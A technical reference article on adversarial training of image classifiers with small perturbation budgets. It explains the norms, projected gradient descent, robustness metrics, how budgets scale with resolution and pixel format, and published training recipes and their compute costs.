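# Slightly robust image classifiers: training against small adversarial perturbations

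## Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

A slightly robust image classifier is a neural network that sorts images into categories and resists very small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. These changes, called adversarial perturbations, can make an ordinary classifier mislabel an image that looks the same to a person. The usual way to make a classifier resist them is adversarial training, in which the developer alters the training images to raise the network's error as much as possible within a fixed perturbation budget, written ε, and trains the network on the altered images. The budget limits the size of the change. A slightly robust classifier is trained with a budget far below those in standard robustness benchmarks.

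### Images, perturbations and their size

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. These numbers, scaled to run from 0 to 1, form a list x. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size for networks trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), the list has 150,528 numbers. Most image files use 8 bits for each number, so the scaled values are multiples of 1/255.

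A classifier with weights θ turns this list into a probability for every possible label and outputs the most probable one. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier did on an image x with correct label y, and is low when the classifier gives y a high probability. An adversarial perturbation δ is a list of the same length as x that someone adds to the image to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Every entry of x + δ must lie between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

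In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered in this way. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign it. They altered a set of varied photographs almost invisibly, and AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, classified every one as an ostrich. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left about half of them correctly classified.

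The ostrich attack is targeted, since the attacker chooses the wrong label t in advance and looks for a δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, t) small. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label and looks for a δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) large. Adversarial training normally uses untargeted attacks.

Both kinds need a measure of size, and two are common. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value:

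‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of the same perturbation can differ greatly. If each of the 150,528 values changes by 1/255, the ℓ∞ norm is about 0.004 and the ℓ2 norm is about 1.5. If one value changes from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same, both norms equal 1. A perturbation budget is therefore meaningful only when its norm is specified.

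The same arithmetic helps explain why tiny changes can have large effects. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a unit that adds up its n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by ε times n times the average size of a weight, but the ℓ∞ norm of the change is still only ε. For a 224 by 224 colour image and a change of 1/255 per value, the total rises by about 590 times the average size of a weight. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way. A change of 0.007 per value was enough to make GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, misclassify a panda.

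### From standard to adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on unmodified images small:

minimise over θ:  E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here E is the average over images and their labels, in practice over the training set. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss that any allowed perturbation could cause:

minimise over θ:  E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

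*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives both of these objectives, with the ℓ2 norm in the second. When ε = 0, the second objective reduces to the first, because the only allowed perturbation is δ = 0 and the maximum is just L(θ, x, y). Standard training is therefore the ε = 0 end of a continuous scale, and slightly robust classifiers are close to that end.

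The formula combines an inner and an outer problem. The inner problem is the attack, which finds the worst perturbation of an image for the current weights. The outer problem is training, which changes the weights to reduce the loss in that worst case. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) centred their method on this min-max form. They pointed out that if the adversarial loss is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. In their survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) trace the form to earlier work by Huang and by Shaham, each with colleagues, in 2015.

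### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the standard approach is to approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, PGD uses gradient ascent here, because the attacker wants to increase the loss. For one image, it works as follows.

1. Start from the image plus a small random perturbation inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is a list g with one entry per value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value rises.
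3. Take a step of size α uphill. Under the ℓ∞ norm, add α to every value whose gradient is positive and subtract α from every value whose gradient is negative. Under the ℓ2 norm, add α · g / ‖g‖₂, which is a move of length α straight along the gradient.
4. Project, meaning pull the result back to the nearest perturbation within the budget, and keep the pixel values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

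The projection also depends on the norm. For example, with a budget of 0.25, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, so the ℓ2 projection halves it to (0.15, 0.2) and keeps its direction. The ℓ∞ projection caps each value at 0.25, giving (0.25, 0.25). A targeted attack uses the same procedure, except that each step descends the loss for the chosen label.

The ℓ∞ version of projected gradient descent, with one step of size ε and no random start, is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed as a quick way to make adversarial examples.

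PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, where no small change to the perturbation increases the loss but a very different perturbation would. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations with nearly the same loss. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, although they could all miss a rare perturbation with a much higher loss.

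### Updating the weights

Once PGD has produced a perturbed image, the developer treats it like any other training example, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and taking a step against it. The aim is to reduce the worst-case loss, but it is not obvious that this step does so, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change.

Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives a way to compute the gradient of the worst-case loss h(θ), which is the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the allowed perturbations δ. If a single perturbation attains that maximum, and the loss varies smoothly with the weights, then the gradient of h equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the perturbed image, with the perturbation held fixed. For example, if there is one weight and the loss is θ · δ, with δ between −ε and ε, the worst choice is δ = ε for positive θ and δ = −ε for negative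 θ, so h(θ) = ε|θ|. At θ = 2, the slope of h is ε, which is also the slope of θ · δ with δ fixed at ε.

Neural networks do not meet the conditions, because common components such as the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) put kinks in the loss, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accordingly describes adversarial training as a heuristic that has worked well in practice. How well it works depends on the attack. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a poor solution to the inner problem can make the weight update misleading.

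Ties cause a further problem, as the toy case also shows. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ counts as worst. If we pick δ = ε, the computed gradient is ε, so the update moves θ below zero and h rises from its minimum. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that the gradient at any worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in which the worst-case loss can rise whatever the learning rate. They also built a corrected update, which gained robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary PGD training still gave better results for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, a very common design, and they wrote that current theory cannot explain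 why. The case for the method therefore rests mostly on experiments, in which the adversarial loss does fall steadily during training.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a stated attack perturbs each image within a stated budget. The attack belongs in the definition because a weak one flatters the network. The results of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the same wide network each time, show how much it can matter:

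| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Perturbed with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Perturbed with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The middle row shows why testing with FGSM alone can mislead. That network looks nearly invulnerable to FGSM, but PGD defeats it on every image. Training on perturbed images began with Szegedy and colleagues, who mixed them with clean ones, and FGSM greatly reduced the computation this required. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM training to cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with PGD made the protection hold against stronger attacks. The gap between the two methods narrows at small perturbation budgets, because the loss is often close to linear so near the original image, and one step then reaches about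 the same point as many.

Networks without adversarial training are as easy to fool in 2026 as they were in 2013. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested two ordinary convolutional networks for face recognition, with clean accuracies of 95.0% and 95.8%. Under AutoAttack, a widely used benchmark attack, at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), the accuracy of both fell to zero. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reports that on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, standard training gave 63.27% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack, while adversarial training with PGD gave 43.15% and 17.44%.

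Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks with random weights usually have this weakness already, so training on ordinary images may not be what creates it. A single gradient step flips the answer. The step's ℓ2 length is the image's ℓ2 length divided by the square root of the number of values in the image, up to a constant. For an image with 150,528 values, the divisor is about 388. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions and does not extend to trained weights.

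Adversarial training reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong ImageNet networks trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The best, a transformer called Swin-L, has 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

### Representations and features

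The last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations. These activations are the network's representation of the image, and all the information that determines the label passes through them. The effect of adversarial training on this representation is easiest to describe in terms of features.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function f that maps an image to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In a deep network, the features are the activations of the penultimate layer. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over clean images is positive, meaning that the feature is correlated with the correct label. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation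 for each image. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push the average below zero.

Fur is a plausible robust feature for telling cats from frogs in photographs, since no faint change to the pixels removes it. A non-robust feature might be a very faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) models the difference with one strong input and many weak ones. The strong input equals +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak input leans towards the label by a tiny amount η, under random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak inputs and η = 0.03, their average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak input by that much against the label,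 which moves the mean to −0.03 and makes the sign wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong input hardly changes. Standard training favours the weak inputs because they are more accurate, while adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong input and is right 95% of the time.

Real photographs seem to contain such patterns as well. Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10 training images, gave each a random new label, and perturbed it slightly until a standard network assigned it that label. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. It must have learned mostly from the faint patterns the perturbations had added. The experiment does not show that every adversarial example works this way, and Ilyas and colleagues cite constructed ones that do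 not.

Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on the budget, because robustness is defined relative to the perturbations the attacker is allowed. In the model above, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, the average of the weak inputs would still centre on 0.02 after the attack and would still be right about 98% of the time. A small budget rules out only the most fragile features, so the network can still use the rest.

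## What counts as slightly robust

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, call a classifier slightly robust if training has made it robust to small-magnitude adversarial examples. They compared ten versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. Salman and colleagues had trained all ten on ImageNet with the same recipe, changing only the ℓ2 budget. The budgets were 0 (a standard network), 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Springer and colleagues place slight robustness at budgets of about 0.03 to 1.

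The range comes from an experiment in which researchers altered photographs until each of the ten networks gave them nearly the same representation as a chosen target image. The researchers then showed the altered photographs and the target to other classifiers and measured how similar those classifiers' representations of them were, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. In Xception, a convolutional network, the average similarity was 0.46 for photographs altered using the standard network, 0.53 for those altered using the network with a budget of 0.03, 0.59 at 0.1, 0.54 at 1 and 0.45 at 3.

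Neither end of the range marks a sudden change. The similarity had already risen to about 0.51 at a budget of 0.01, below the range. At the upper end, none of the ten budgets lies between 1 and 3, so the effect could fade anywhere in that gap.

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold or a name. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses "little robustness" and "small-budget adversarial training", and *The Scissors Effect* (2026) still uses the first term. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) describes adversarial training with a "low max-perturbation bound" and calls the resulting networks "not so robust". But Salman and colleagues call their ImageNet networks with an ℓ2 budget of 3 "highly robust". The budget also has other names, such as "robustness parameter".

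### Three ways to draw the line

One could draw the line by training budget, by measured robust accuracy or by behaviour.

The training budget is the simplest choice, because the developer sets it before training and anyone can repeat the training with the same number. But networks trained with the same budget can differ in robustness. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, tested three networks that Salman and colleagues trained with the same recipe at ℓ∞ 4/255. Under AutoAttack at that budget, the robust accuracy was 25.32% for a ResNet-18, 34.96% for a ResNet-50 and 38.14% for a ResNet-50 with wider layers.

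The budget can be even more misleading when the training attack is weak. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) describes catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained from scratch with FGSM loses almost all its robustness to stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a network with FGSM at a benchmark-size budget, 8/255, and it had no protection against PGD.

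Robust accuracy avoids this problem because it is measured on the finished network, but choosing the test is difficult. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 1/255 and attacked it with ten-step PGD. It classified 34.33% of the images correctly at an attack budget of 4/255, but only 4.53% at 8/255. A standard network scored 0.01% and 0.00% at the same budgets. The gap between the two networks is therefore clear at 4/255 but small at 8/255.

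Stronger attacks push the scores of weak networks even closer together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities besides accuracy, avoids AutoAttack as its main test because it pushed nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. A smaller test budget would separate weak networks better, but someone would still have to pick a cut-off, and architecture would still affect the result. If "slightly robust" meant robust accuracy below 30% at ℓ∞ 4/255, the ResNet-18 above would qualify, even though it was trained at the full benchmark budget.

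The range given by Springer and colleagues is based on behaviour. On this approach, a network is slightly robust if it shows some effect that standard networks lack and that fades at larger training budgets. The best-known such effect is that adversarial images made on the network fool other networks unusually often. Zhang and colleagues found that this success rate rises with the training budget and then falls. *The Scissors Effect* tested ImageNet ResNet-50s trained under the ℓ∞ norm and found the highest rates at budgets of 0.5/255 and 1/255. Since 0.5/255 was the smallest non-zero budget tested, the true peak could be at a smaller one.

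This approach ties the term to something useful, but the range depends on which effect is measured and how. Springer and colleagues found that the overlap in representations peaked at budgets of about 0.1 to 0.5 when the other networks were convolutional, and at about 0.5 to 1 when they were transformers, which have a very different architecture. A developer also has to train a series of networks to find the range. The definition can also become circular. If "slightly robust" means "in the range where attacks carry over best", then attacks on slightly robust networks carry over well by definition.

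The training budget is therefore the most practical label, as long as the developer states its units and tests the finished network to check that the training worked.

### Grey levels and 8-bit files

An 8-bit file stores each value as one of 256 levels, 1/255 apart, often called grey levels even in colour images. If a perturbation of ℓ2 size ε changes all n values of an image equally, each value changes by ε/√n, which in grey levels is

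255 · ε / √n

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so √n is about 388. Spread evenly, an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 changes each value by about 0.066 of a grey level, and a budget of 3 changes each by about 2 levels.

A file cannot store 0.066 of a level. The smallest change it can hold is one whole level in one value, and changing k values by one level each gives an ℓ2 norm of √k/255. A budget of ε thus allows at most (255ε)² such changes. For ε = 0.1 this is 25.5², or 650 values out of 150,528, which is less than half a percent of the image. The same arithmetic gives the following for the nine non-zero budgets on the ImageNet scale:

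| ℓ2 budget | Change per value if spread evenly (grey levels) | Values that can change by one level in an 8-bit file |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 6 |
| 0.03 | 0.020 | 58 |
| 0.05 | 0.033 | 162 |
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 650 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 4,064 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 16,256 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 65,025 |
| 3 | 1.97 | all 150,528 |
| 5 | 3.29 | all 150,528 |

Changing every value by one level takes an ℓ2 budget of about 1.52, which is more than any budget in the slightly robust range. Rounding removes any evenly spread perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below about 0.76, because each value has moved by less than half a level and rounds back to its original level. PGD's perturbations are uneven, so parts of them can survive rounding. Rounding can even make a perturbation larger, since a change of 0.6 levels becomes a change of 1.

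Attack designers have had to account for the rounding of pixel values to integers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) treats pixel values as continuous while searching for a perturbation and rounds them at the end. If rounding spoils the attack, the method searches nearby images by changing one value at a time until the attack works again. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) warns that the perturbations in recent papers had become so small that rounding affects them a lot. A floating-point image format, such as some versions of TIFF, could store the fractional values, but *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that such formats are rare outside specialist fields and that common formats such as PNG and JPG use 8-bit integers.

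Training at ℓ2 0.1 still affects what the network learns, even though an attacker restricted to 8-bit files could use only a small part of what that budget allows. During training, the perturbed images stay in memory as floating-point numbers, so the network receives changes of a small fraction of an 8-bit level. Training on them discourages the network from reacting sharply to tiny changes around each training image.

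### Resolution, norms and pixel scales

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels and has 3,072 values. An ℓ2 budget of 0.05 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.23 of a grey level. For a fixed ℓ2 budget, this change is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of values. The ImageNet input has 49 times as many values, so the same budget allows seven times as much change per value on CIFAR-10. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 changes each value by 0.33 of a level on ImageNet, well inside the slightly robust range, but by 2.3 levels on CIFAR-10, where it is a benchmark budget.

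The difference in image size may explain why, when Springer and colleagues repeated their representation experiment on CIFAR-10, the overlap peaked at budgets several times lower than on ImageNet. The peak was at 0.03 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and, for convolutional networks, at 0.1 to 0.5 on ImageNet. Per value, these budgets are 0.14 to 0.23 of a level on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 to 0.33 of a level on ImageNet, so the two ranges overlap. This is suggestive at best, because there are only two datasets and they differ in much more than resolution.

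Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, propose a general rule for scaling budgets. For images with d values and an attack measured in the ℓp norm, they set

ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p)

where ε_∞ is a fixed change per value. For the ℓ2 norm, p = 2 and the budget grows with the square root of the number of values. The rule keeps the average ratio between the length of the image and the length of the perturbation constant across norms and image sizes. They suggest that it could therefore correspond to a constant threshold of human perception, but they did not test this on people, and they regard finding a norm that matches human perception as a separate project.

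For an image with n values, an ℓ∞ budget of e permits an ℓ2 size of up to e√n, reached when every value changes by the full e. On a 224 by 224 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 permits an ℓ2 size of up to about 6.1. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 permits up to about 1.7.

These figures are upper limits, and training at the converted budget would not give an equivalent network. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change every value at once, but by no more than 4 grey levels each. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 allows a change of 25 levels to a single value, but is too small for a change of 4 levels to all of them. Clean accuracy gives a rough practical comparison. The ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained at ℓ∞ 4/255 has a clean accuracy of 63.86%, close to the 62.83% of their ℓ2 3 network. By that measure, the ℓ∞ budget is comparable to an ℓ2 budget of about half its upper limit. The same is roughly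 true at ℓ∞ 0.5/255, where the limit is 0.76 and the clean accuracy falls between those for ℓ2 0.25 and 0.5.

An image's detail matters as well as its number of values, and enlarging an image adds values without adding detail. When Salman and colleagues reused their ImageNet networks on other datasets, they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to ImageNet size. Each original pixel then covers about 49 new ones, and the ℓ2 distance between two images grows about sevenfold, so a budget of 3 on the enlarged images is comparable to about 0.4 on the originals. The best budget for CIFAR-10 was 3, but for most of the other datasets it was an order of magnitude smaller. When they shrank the images in all twelve datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the relation between budget and accuracy became nearly the same as for CIFAR-10. They do not regard this as conclusive, but it fits the idea that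 a budget is small or large relative to the detail that distinguishes the classes.

Pixel scaling also causes confusion. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every budget is 255 times as large, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 becomes 25.5. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* gives its ℓ∞ budgets as 4 or 8 and divides by 255 afterwards, and Aggarwal and colleagues call a network trained at 1/255 AT-1. An "ε = 1" given without a norm or scale might therefore mean an ℓ2 budget of 1, the top of the slightly robust range on ImageNet, or an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale would let the attacker replace the image with any other. Many developers also divide each colour channel by its standard deviation, about 0.23 on ImageNet, before the image enters the network. An ε of 0.1 applied after that step is about 0.023 on the 0-to-1 scale.

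The symbol ε can refer to the training budget or the attack budget, and Springer and colleagues use it for both. They trained networks at ℓ2 budgets such as 0.1, but the adversarial images they made with those networks had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, which permits an ℓ2 size of about 24. "Slightly robust" describes the training, and attacks made with such a network can be hundreds of times larger than the training budget.

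### Small budgets beside the benchmarks

Croce and colleagues rank CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and ImageNet networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They don't rank ImageNet networks at ℓ2, but researchers often use an ℓ2 budget of 3 as the fully robust case. Springer and colleagues, for instance, chose networks trained at that budget when attacking defended classifiers. The table compares these budgets with the small ones, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

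| Images | Budget | Largest ℓ2 size allowed | Grey levels per value at that size | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ℓ2 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Bottom of the slightly robust range |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 1 | 1 | 0.66 | Top of the slightly robust range |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 0.5/255 | 0.76 | 0.5 | Small ℓ∞ training budget |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 3 | 3 | 1.97 | Common fully robust training budget |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 6.09 | 4 | Benchmark |
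| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 | Small ℓ2 training budget |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 1/255 | 0.22 | 1 | Small ℓ∞ training budget |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | Benchmark |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 1.74 | 8 | Benchmark |

The benchmark budgets are conventions too, and their realism is disputed. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue that AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255 is "unrealistically strong" because a simple filter could catch the altered images before they reach the classifier. They trained a detector on the frequency patterns of clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, one version missed none of the AutoAttack images but missed 53% of those made with DeepFool, an attack that seeks the smallest perturbation that changes the label. AutoAttack also became easier to detect as image resolution increased.

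The size of the budget is probably only part of the reason, since AutoAttack remained easy to detect when they lowered ε. They also didn't test attacks designed to evade the detector, and such attacks might have done much better. Still, the DeepFool result suggests that an attacker who has to get past a filter may do better with the smallest perturbation that works than with one that uses the full benchmark budget.

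## Training with a small budget, step by step

A developer who wants a slightly robust classifier usually trains several networks, each with a different budget, and keeps the one that suits the task. The training loop is the same as for fully robust networks, except for ε and the attack's step size.

### The training loop

The pseudocode below uses the ℓ2 norm, with comments giving the ℓ∞ version of any line that differs. K is the number of attack steps, α is the attack's step size and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

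```
choose a norm, a grid of budgets and a number of attack steps K
for each budget ε in the grid:
    θ ← new random weights
    α ← 2ε / K
    for each epoch (one pass through the training images):
        set the learning rate η
        for each batch of images x with labels y, pixels from 0 to 1:
            δ ← 0, or a random perturbation within the budget
            repeat K times:
                g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
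                δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂           # ℓ∞: δ + α · sign(g)
                δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)       # ℓ∞: clip δ to [−ε, ε]
                δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
            g_θ ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
            θ ← θ − η · g_θ
        test on held-out images with a longer PGD attack
```

The first step is to choose the norm, because it determines what the budgets mean. Salman and colleagues trained ImageNet networks under both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Each budget in their ℓ2 grid is between 1.7 and 3 times the one before, and their ℓ∞ budgets double from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Multiplicative spacing makes sense when the ℓ2 budgets of interest run from 0.03 to 1, since equal steps of 0.1 would put nearly all the networks at the upper end. Someone interested only in slight robustness can stop at an ℓ2 budget of 1.

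The attack divides the gradient by its length, or keeps only its signs, so that every step has the chosen size. It does this because ordinary gradient steps are typically too small (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019, *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*). If the network already classifies an image confidently, the loss is almost flat around that image, and an unscaled gradient would hardly move it.

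A random start is optional with several attack steps, but it can matter a great deal with only one. The developer must also choose between training from scratch and fine-tuning a standard network. Salman and colleagues trained every network from scratch with the same settings, so differences within their grid come from the budget and chance. Fine-tuning could take less compute, especially at a small ε, where the new objective is close to the old one. But the result would also depend on the starting network and the length of the fine-tuning, which makes a grid harder to interpret.

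### Two complete recipes

Salman and colleagues published their training settings for ImageNet, and Springer and colleagues published theirs for CIFAR-10. Both groups used stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after every batch. They also used momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero.

| Setting | Salman and colleagues, ImageNet | Springer and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
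|---|---|---|
| Non-zero ℓ2 budgets | nine, from 0.01 to 5 | the lowest seven of the same nine, up to 1 |
| ℓ∞ budgets | 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | none |
| Epochs | 90 | 100 |
| Batch size | 512 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by 10 every 30 epochs | 0.01 |
| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Attack steps | 3 | 7 |
| Attack step size | 2ε/3 | 0.3ε |
| Total distance of the steps | 2ε | 2.1ε |

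Springer and colleagues trained with Robustness, a public Python library for adversarial training, and used data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips and crops).

Salman and colleagues used the same learning rates, number of epochs and number of attack steps (three) at ε = 0.01 as at ε = 5, so these settings are not specific to small budgets.

### The step size

In both recipes, the steps add up to about 2ε, the diameter of the ball of allowed perturbations. An attack that starts at random on the wrong side of the ball can therefore still cross it. An attack that starts from the unmodified image needs only ε to reach the edge, and it can use the rest to move along the edge if the gradient has changed direction. The ten-step attack in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) also takes steps that add up to 2ε,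 each of size 2ε/10.

For an ImageNet network with ε = 0.1, the step size is 0.067. The first step moves the image a distance of 0.067 from the original. If the gradient kept its direction, the second step would bring the distance to about 0.133, so the projection reduces it to 0.1. The third step can then correct the direction.

The step size has to shrink with ε because, when a step is too long, the projection almost erases the step before it. At ε = 3 the recipe gives a step of 2. If the developer lowers ε to 0.1 but leaves the step at 2, each step is 20 times the budget. The attack moves a distance of 2 along the current gradient, and the projection brings it back to 0.1. The previous perturbation, at most 0.1 long, can change the direction of the result by no more than about 3 degrees. Three steps then achieve roughly what one would, with three times the computation. Under the ℓ∞ norm,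 any step of 2ε or more pushes every value with a non-zero gradient to +ε or −ε, wherever it was before.

Leaving the step size too small after raising ε is a worse error. If a developer raises ε from 0.1 to 3 but keeps the old step size of 0.067, a three-step attack can move at most 0.2 from the image. The projection then has no effect, and the network trains only against these small perturbations, although its stated ε is 3.

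### Why few steps are enough

If the loss were linear within the budget, one step would find the worst perturbation, which would be ε · g / ‖g‖₂ under the ℓ2 norm and the FGSM perturbation under the ℓ∞ norm. At a small budget the loss is nearly linear, so later steps only need to correct for a slight change in the gradient's direction.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at every ℓ∞ budget from 1/255 to 16/255, using one, two and ten attack steps and some faster variants. They tested each network at its own training budget with 50-step PGD. All the methods performed almost equally well up to 6/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, this was true up to 4/255. Even at 8/255, in a run that later failed, the average loss under PGD was initially at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM.

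These budgets are large for slight robustness. On CIFAR-10, 6/255 is three quarters of the benchmark budget. So using three steps, as in the ImageNet recipe, is a cautious choice for a small budget.

### What it costs

Each attack step needs one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. The weight update needs one more pair of passes. Training with a K-step attack therefore takes K + 1 pairs per batch, while standard training takes one. The ImageNet recipe needs 4 pairs and the CIFAR-10 recipe needs 8.

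ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, or roughly 2,500 batches of 512. Ninety epochs require about 225,000 weight updates and 900,000 pairs of forward and backward passes. For a single architecture, the whole ℓ2 grid of nine adversarially trained networks and one standard network takes as much computation as 37 standard training runs.

Measured times fit this count closely. In *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), three kinds of adversarial training ran on the same graphics card until the network reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255:

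| Method | Pairs of passes per update | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with 7 steps | 8 | 104.94 | 10 | 17.49 |
| Single-step training | 2 | 25.36 | 15 | 6.34 |
| "Free" training | 1 | 13.08 | 80 | 17.44 |

"Free" training uses the same backward pass to update the perturbation and the weights. It repeats each batch eight times so that the perturbation can grow. The times per epoch are in the ratio 8.0 to 1.9 to 1, which almost exactly matches the ratio of the passes. But "free" training needed so many more epochs that it took as long as PGD.

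A step takes as long with a small budget as with a large one. On ImageNet, single-step training took Wong and colleagues 12.14 hours on four graphics cards, whether the budget was 2/255 or 4/255. A small budget saves time only by letting the developer use fewer steps safely.

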